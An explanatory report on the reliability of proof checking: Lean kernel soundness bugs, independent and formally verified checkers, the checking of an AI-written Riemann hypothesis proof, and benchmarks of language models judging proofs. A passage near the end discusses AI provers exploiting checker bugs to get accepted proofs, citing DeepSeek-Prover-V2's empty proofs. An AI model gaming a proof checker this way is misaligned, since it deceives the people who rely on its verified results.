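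The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), published in mid-September, mentions three soundness issues that AI testing uncovered. These may include the two from 21 August.

### Bugs outside the kernel's own code

A kernel with perfect logic can still give a wrong answer if the software it runs on fails. Lean's official kernel runs on Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object to determine when its memory can be reused. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a malicious file could create so many references to an object that the counter overflowed and returned to zero. The runtime would then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could have developed this bug into a proof of `False`. The checker nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it was not affected.

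Lean also relies on an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with large whole numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean's results wrong in rare cases, and Lean's Linux releases had included one of those versions. The August release uses a newer one. By default, the kernel now also rejects natural numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes.

A third kind of bug matters only if a proof relies on the results of compiled code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one that the security company's staff found while using GPT-5.6. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text string. If the starting position was far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could use both results to show that an empty string equals a non-empty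 one, and then derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

Lean's editor marked this proof with the usual blue ticks, but the proof's list of axioms contained a `_native` entry, a warning to anyone who read it. A kernel bug, by contrast, can leave the list looking normal.

### Do independent checkers help?

Paulson, who created Isabelle, argued on 30 July that independent checkers have not helped so far. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case the independent checker nanoda had failed too. Lean has to store a full record of each proof so that other programs can check it, which takes a lot of memory. In Isabelle's tradition, the kernel carries out each inference as the proof proceeds and needs no such record.

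Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs that OpenAI's AI had just found. This is good evidence that kernels written separately tend to have different bugs. It is weaker evidence that independent checkers catch errors in practice, because the searchers already knew about each bug before testing it on nanoda, and some bugs could not have produced a false theorem. The tests showed what nanoda would catch, whereas Paulson's claim was about what independent checkers had caught so far.

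The August release then provided an exception. Of the six bugs in the table with a known result for nanoda, the current version rejected the exploits for five and accepted the one for the sixth. People found these bugs by attacking the official kernel, so five out of six does not measure how often nanoda would catch an unknown bug. A second kernel still clearly reduces the risk, but it has to be up to date.

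A second checker also has to be different from the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers and tests, had 36 checkers by December 2026. If many of them share code or copy the same design, running all 36 adds less protection than running 36 independent checkers would.

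Paulson's preferred solution is a smaller kernel. Developers can construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic principles, in set theory or in Isabelle's logic. A mistake in the construction produces an error message instead of a contradiction. This approach requires a lot of tedious work from the developers.

Lean's history supports this argument. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire history. Lean 4 added built-in arithmetic with large numbers, nested inductive types and direct extraction of components from structures, mainly for speed, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs. The problems of 2026 involved the same three features. The official kernel's Collatz bug was in nested inductive types, nanoda's bug was in component extraction, and the faulty GMP versions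 affected large-number arithmetic.

Lean's developers have partly accepted the point. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels. But they rejected a proposal to restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could send a malformed definition to the kernel. De Moura argues that an attacker could write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel must reject malformed definitions without relying on the rest of Lean.

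### Kernels with a proof of correctness

Testing rarely finds soundness bugs because they tend to occur in situations that the developer never considered. A proof about the kernel itself can cover every situation. Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried a less ambitious approach, asking Claude on 30 July to build a checker that would use set theory to justify each step it took. This would certify each proof the checker accepted, but would not show that the checker was correct in general. The checker worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

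This attempt produced a useful tool that builds any inductive type from a few basic ones and proves that the result follows the expected rules. This approach is close to what Paulson recommends. The tool rejected both of OpenAI's exploits of the equality bug.

Breitner then supervised Claude closely as it wrote con-leche, a kernel in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of definitions, theorems and axioms, and the model gives each expression a meaning as a set. The theorem rules out a proof of `False` as follows:

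1. In the model, an expression of a given type is a member of the set that represents the type.
2. Lean treats a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs. `False` has none, so the empty set represents it.
3. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

The proof covers con-leche's program as well as Lean's logic, so it rules out both a flaw in the theory and a missing check in the code. According to de Moura, con-leche is also faster than the official kernel, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with about 31% fewer machine instructions.

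The guarantee depends on three assumptions. One is that set theory is consistent. Con-leche's model follows an earlier one by Carneiro, which uses the standard axioms together with inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into set theory of this kind, and standard set theory into that logic. A contradiction in these axioms would therefore affect much more than Lean.

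Users also have to trust the official kernel, since it checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This is less circular than it looks, because a kernel bug would matter only if that proof happened to exploit it, and the known exploits took deliberate effort. Machine checking is still worthwhile, even for experts. When Carneiro set out to formalise his own earlier proofs about Lean's logic, he found an error in a technical lemma, which turned several theorems back into conjectures. The consistency result still held because it had another proof.

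The third assumption is that Lean's compiler and runtime execute con-leche correctly. The runtime bugs of August showed that this can fail, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. Aeneas, a tool for reasoning about Rust programs in Lean, helped to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. For both checkers to accept a false proof because of faulty compilation or memory handling, Lean's software and Rust's would both have to fail on the same input.

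Lean4lean may become a third verified kernel. In October, de Moura expected its verification to be finished within a few months. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, though nobody had published it.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. Experts had examined Mathlib's formal statement of it long before there was a proof. The formal statement also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to give it one.

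Many people began checking the proof at once. The mathematician Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results by that evening:

| Checker | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Official kernel | accepted all 175,187 compiled files; a second check, on the exported proof, was still running |
| nanoda | accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
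| con-leche, newest version | accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all the files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined to check it |

In the last result, those older versions stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they didn't support one inductive type in it. Stopping this way is safer than guessing, but a user has to distinguish "no verdict" from "false".

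The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string function bug that Trail of Bits found. The bug can't have helped the proof pass, because the proof's list of axioms contained only Lean's three standard ones, with no entry for compiled code.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. By then con-ron and several independent checkers in different programming languages had also accepted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, which contains no runnable code that could interfere with a checker. Two separate tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's statement. The proof therefore passed all four tests for a Lean proof. A kernel bug could explain this result only if that bug, or several different ones, had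 caused every checker, including the verified ones, to accept an invalid proof.

### How the risk compares with a wrong statement

Between 13% and 22% of formal statements missed the intended result in the audits of *Formal Conjectures* and the *Annals* statements and in the Xena Project's count for OpenAI's theorems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis also does not state the document's main result.

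Accidental reliance on a kernel bug seems to be extremely rare. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, and the checker con-leche can check all of them. If con-leche's consistency proof is right, none of these theorems was accepted because of a soundness bug in the official kernel. With no failures in that many theorems, the rate for similar code is probably below 1 in 100,000. A formal statement with no independent review has perhaps a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, so for proofs written in good faith, the statement is thousands of times more likely to be at fault than the kernel. This estimate is rough, and unreviewed AI-written code could fail more often than Mathlib's code, which people review carefully.

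No such estimate is possible for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows of an unfixed bug can succeed every time. AI has also made bugs much easier to find. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. The closest case to a counterexample is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose empty proofs passed because a bug hid a warning. That bug was outside the kernel, and listing the axioms exposed it. Breitner's observation is reassuring about the agents people have used so far, but a successful exploit would be hard to notice, and developers who reward models for accepted proofs would also be rewarding such exploits.

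Running extra kernels is an easy precaution against both accidents and attacks. Con-leche needed about three minutes and 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. No kernel can replace an expert's reading of the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, which would take far longer than such a check.

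## How reliable are language models as proof checkers?

Lean's kernel can check only proofs written in Lean. Models write most of their proofs in prose, and other models check most of those because experts can't read them all. A checker can pass a flawed proof (a false acceptance) or fail a sound one (a false rejection). Even the best models in recent tests often make both mistakes on difficult proofs.

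### What a pass is worth

Suppose a checker detects 90% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 proofs.

| Flawed proofs in the batch | Sound proofs that pass | Flawed proofs that pass | Share of passes that are sound | Share of rejections that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one in twenty) | 855 | 5 | 99.4% | 32% |
| 500 (half) | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
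| 950 (nineteen in twenty) | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99.4% |

The checker is equally good in every row. When flaws are rare, most of its rejections are wrong but nearly every pass is right, as in the audits of formal statements. On very hard problems, where flaws are common, most passes are wrong but nearly every rejection is right.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, turn this into a cost for human reviewers. Let p be the share of proofs that are sound, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Reviewers who read every proof that passes will read, for each sound proof they find, an average of

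1 + (1 − p)a / (p(1 − r)) proofs.

This comes to 1.01, 1.1 and 3.1 for the three rows. A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. In the last row, a checker that rejected everything would be 95% accurate but would discard every discovery.

### Tests on proofs that experts have labelled

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 888 model-written proofs of problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end, separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation, and marked the first fatal error. Other collections, such as the one in *FaithSieve* (2026), mark the first wrong step, which may be a recoverable error that comes well before the fatal one.

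The table gives results, in percent, for five of the eleven models. For the last column, another model compared each checker's explanation with the experts' analysis. That model's judgments matched human assessments 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
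| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 29.4 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 33.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 62.1 | 35.0 |

If half the proofs in a batch were flawed, about 75% of the proofs that GPT-5.5 passed would be sound, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason, which could lead an author to fix the wrong thing.

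These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model gave conflicting verdicts in repeated checks and dropped the obvious cases.

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission or an unusual choice of notation as an error. It accepted 112 flawed proofs. Of these, 74 contained errors of reasoning, such as false claims or unjustified leaps, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

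Skill at writing proofs carries over only partly to checking them. On 31 problems used in both the writing and checking tests, models that wrote more correct proofs also tended to reject more flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation between writing and overall checking performance was only 0.21, partly because GPT-5.5, the best model at writing proofs, rejected almost half of the sound proofs in this subset.

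*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades. Claude Fable 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 85.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so it doesn't show the error rate for each group. If both error rates were 15%, about 71% of the proofs a model passed would be correct, since only about 30% of the proofs in this collection earned full marks.

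Neither test gave the models a reference solution. Checking is easier with one, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models are good enough for pass-or-fail grading when they have it. However, a new theorem has no reference solution to compare a proof with.

### Judging Lean proofs without running Lean

Lean rejects a proof whether it fails only in the last line or makes no sense from the start. Developers who train provers would like a judge that can give partial credit, so *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can evaluate Lean proofs by reading them. The benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and a wrong one. A model saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if it chose the correct proof both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

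Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8%. It chose correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. A small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 almost always chose the first proof, so it scored 94.9% when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. Provers that specialise in Lean did worst overall, perhaps because they are rewarded in training for writing correct proofs but never trained to find errors.

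The table gives the percentage of pairs that three models judged correctly. Selene is a model trained specifically to judge other models' answers.

| How the wrong proof went wrong | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one small change to a correct proof | 46 | 26 | 44 |
| a failed proof with added comments that defend it | 52 | 40 | 44 |
| Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72 | 38 | 96 |
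| a typical model mistake, such as using the wrong hypothesis | 50 | 46 | 18 |
| a long, sophisticated-looking argument | 60 | 36 | 20 |

Selene easily noticed that a Python program is not a Lean proof but was poor at following the logic. The low scores in the second row suggest that confident comments can mislead a judge, but they do not prove it, because Ulusan and colleagues did not show the models the same failed proofs without the comments.

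The models only had to pick the better of two proofs, so these percentages are not false acceptance rates. Anyone who has a Lean proof should use Lean to check it.

### Judging each step against what it uses

The simplest way to check a prose proof is to show it to a model and ask whether it is correct. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, suspected that long proofs distract the model with irrelevant text. Their method has four stages:

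1. For each step, a model lists the earlier steps that it directly uses.
2. The model looks for calculation errors in the step alone.
3. It judges whether the step is consistent with the listed premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
4. A program follows the links between steps and marks any step that is correct in itself but depends on a wrong one.

The table shows how accurately two models classified the steps of wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems, in percent.

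| Kind of step | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 (70B), whole solution | Llama 3.1 (70B), premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 95.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| contains an error | 48.2 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 75.3 |
| follows from an earlier error | 13.2 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 57.5 |

For both models, the largest gain was on steps that inherit an error, which the program finds mechanically once the links are in place. Someone who only wants to know whether a solution contains an error benefits less. Showing the models only the premises also makes them less accurate on correct solutions, and this loss grows with difficulty. On competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct solutions fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama's from 96.2% to 77.9%.

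Mistakes in the links had little effect on GPT-4o's accuracy on the competition problems, which averaged 76.5% with its own links and 76.8% with the reference links. Another model, o1-preview, produced both the reference links and the error labels. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 5 of the error labels.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. When given the whole solution, GPT-4o was 75.3% accurate on arithmetic solutions with planted errors but only 53.8% accurate on solutions with a model's own errors. Benchmarks made by adding errors to correct proofs may therefore make checkers look more reliable than they are.

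### Passing only steps that can be written out in full

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, reverses the usual task. The model doesn't look for errors directly but tries to expand each step into a detailed derivation, and a failure to do so is a sign of a gap. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model splits the proof into the smallest steps it can and marks each one "open".
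2. It expands a step and lists separately what it takes from the proof, what it takes from outside sources, and what is trivial background.
3. It marks the step "verified" only if the derivation is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source and applies here.
4. It marks the step "flawed" only if it can point to a definite fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then re-examines the fault and may reopen the step.
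5. It accepts the proof if every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five further rounds bring no progress.

The model must keep the original reasoning. Otherwise, it could replace a bad step with a good argument of its own and pass a proof that the author never gave.

Sun tested this on 21 proofs (11 sound, 10 flawed) from First Proof's first batch of research problems. The results are averages over three runs, so some are fractions.

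| Method | Sound proofs rejected (of 11) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4, told to be strict and read sentence by sentence | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, given one sentence at a time | 2 | 1 |
| Codex 5.4, expanding each step | 3 | 0 |

None of the simpler methods detected the flaw in one proof by Google's system Aletheia. Sun attributes such failures to "context poisoning", in which polished, rigorous-looking text makes a false claim seem plausible, especially in a field where the model's knowledge is weak. Expanding the steps required the model to find support for each claim, and the false claim in this proof had no support.

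Giving the model one sentence at a time produced the right verdict on 18 of the 21 proofs, the same number as the full method, which made one fewer false acceptance but one more false rejection. A checker that misses a quarter of all flawed proofs would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 18. The abstract of the conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, calls the detailed expansion "indispensable", but this test doesn't establish that.

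Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs when asked simply to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussion of the First Proof problems. If so, other models in this and similar tests could also have been trained on discussion of the test problems.

The three false rejections all involved unstated conventions. Two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described only as positive semi-definite, which allows those entries to be zero, but experts assume they are positive. The third proof relied on a group being linear, which specialists also assume without saying so. The checker accepted this proof once it was given a reference solution and the problem's conditions. The objections did not justify rejecting the proofs, but a reader from outside the field might have found them useful.

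### Splitting a proof into modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a compromise between prose and Lean. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a short proof, all in ordinary language. The modules may not depend on each other in a circle. Checking then proceeds in four steps:

1. The model compares the rewritten proof with the original and repairs any differences.
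2. It checks each module separately, taking the results that the module cites from other modules as given.
3. A further call to the model weighs the reported errors and gives a verdict at the level of strictness the user has chosen.
4. The whole process runs several times, and one rejection is enough to reject the proof.

The paper's example is a solution to an olympiad problem. An earlier result shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That does not follow, since S could be {1, −2}. The result and the lemma are easy to compare when they are next to each other in one module, but harder when they are pages apart.

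*Pseudo-Formalization* reports a test of GPT-5.5 on 16 refereed proofs from First Proof's second batch. The model found 66% of the errors with the paper's method and 54% when it read the proofs whole. Precision was about the same, at 77% and 76%. Only three of the 16 proofs were sound, so the test provides little evidence about how often the model rejects sound proofs. The researchers also left out proofs on which the referees disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

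Another test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed roughly 40% of the known errors. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real, because the authors disclosed only the mistakes they knew about.

On olympiad proofs, removing any part of the method made it worse. But judging the rewritten proof as a whole, without the module-by-module checks, still worked better than having a model read the original, so stating premises and conclusions explicitly seems to help by itself.

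### Asking more than once

A single run's verdict depends partly on chance, so many systems run the checker several times. Majority judging uses the most common verdict. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three runs of GPT-5.5 pass it. One of the benchmark's authors read ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct, but reviewed no rejected proofs, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

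Majority voting removes only random mistakes. If a model gives the wrong verdict on a proof 70% of the time, extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. Nie and colleagues took up to 64 votes per proof and found that the benefit levelled off.

A stricter rule accepts a proof only if every run passes it. Kong and colleagues used this rule with a checker they had trained on expert labels, and tested it on 94 proofs not used in training. Requiring all eight runs to pass a proof raised the share of flawed proofs detected from 77.0% to 85.0%, and the share of sound proofs rejected from 18.6% to 20.6%. If the runs had been independent, the checker would have detected almost every flawed proof and rejected 81% of the sound ones. The actual changes were small because runs of the same model mostly give the same verdict.

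Nie and colleagues suggest using the extra runs instead to find possible errors and then judge each one separately, because a specific objection is easier to judge than a whole proof. One call to the model looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, with the full text always in view. Separate calls then judge each proposed error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious. The system rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error is high enough.

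The table shows the percentage of flawed proofs that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b detected when it could reject at most 5% of the sound ones.

| Proofs | 16 votes on the whole proof | Proposed errors judged separately | The same, after training the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad and Putnam level) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| First Proof (research) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

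The researchers chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs they tested on, so results on new proofs would probably be somewhat worse. In the Putnam set, the sound proofs are official solutions and the flawed ones are by AI, so a judge could score higher by recognising the writing style. This may be why training helped so much on that set and not at all on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the sound and the flawed proofs.

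### Omissions and shared mistakes

Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave four commercial models 200 proofs and asked them to label every step as correct or incorrect. Each model labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. All four made mistakes on the same 26 proofs, whereas only about one such proof would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

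To create the answer key, a Claude model wrote each step in both prose and Lean. Lean checked the formal version, and if it failed, a second model call decided whether the error was in the mathematics or only in the code. In an audit of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, another Claude model judged that 26 of 60 steps labelled incorrect were sound, so some of those 26 labels may be wrong.

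One of the 26 proofs concerns 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. The goal is to show that the product of some four of them is a perfect fourth power, and the first stage is to collect pairs whose product is a perfect square. Step 5 is the claim that n numbers give at least (n − 512)/2 such pairs, because any 513 of them include one. The answer key marks this step as unjustified, but the argument works because removing a pair leaves n − 2 numbers, and (n − 2 − 512)/2 + 1 = (n − 512)/2.

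The real gap seems to be in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. Two pairs can share a root, since 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². The proof omits this case, which is easy to handle because the two products multiply to the required fourth power, 2 × 18 × 4 × 9 = 6⁴. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, so they may have been right. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step.

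Another of the 26 proofs is incomplete. It has to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero, but it ends after 19 steps, having derived an inequality and named a sum S, without producing either number. All four models accepted every step. Such a proof contains no false statement, so a checker notices the fault only if it checks what is left to prove. By contrast, all four models found a false algebraic identity in the middle of a different proof.

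These examples are consistent with the 25 structural faults that GPT-5.5 missed in the test by Kong and colleagues. They suggest that omissions are harder to detect than false claims, but neither study compares detection rates for the two.

### Undefined terms and contradictions

None of these benchmarks gives a separate detection rate for undefined terms or for internal contradictions. Ulusan and colleagues excluded undefined variables as too obvious, which they are in Lean but not in prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use ten error classes, which include neither fault.

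Only one of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted fell into Kong and colleagues' category for unsupported premises and misapplied theorems. They do not report how many flawed proofs in total had such an error, so the detection rate is unknown. The category also covers more than contradictions, since a premise can be unsupported without contradicting anything.

For contradictions, the nearest thing to a measurement is still Gandolfi's small test of o1 in probability.

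Methods that check steps separately could be especially weak here. In the made-up argument about n and n+1, every step follows from the parity hypotheses, so a checker has to compare the hypotheses with each other to find the fault. None of the three step-by-step methods explicitly requires this comparison.

### Comparison with human referees

Human experts also disagree about proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7, giving the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.76 with each other, higher than any of the 20 models scored against the expert grades. The paper also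 cites about 90% agreement between human graders who only mark competition solutions right or wrong.

Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is proved needs a correct verdict more than an exact grade. None of these studies measures how often human referees accept a flawed proof, but individual cases show that they sometimes do. Nie and colleagues found mistakes in papers that leading journals had already published. They also ran their system with leading commercial models on 11 of OpenAI's mathematics preprints and found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed. The main results of the preprints still held after correction.

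An earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, contained an error. Its human readers missed it, and so did Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review. Nie and colleagues' system found it.
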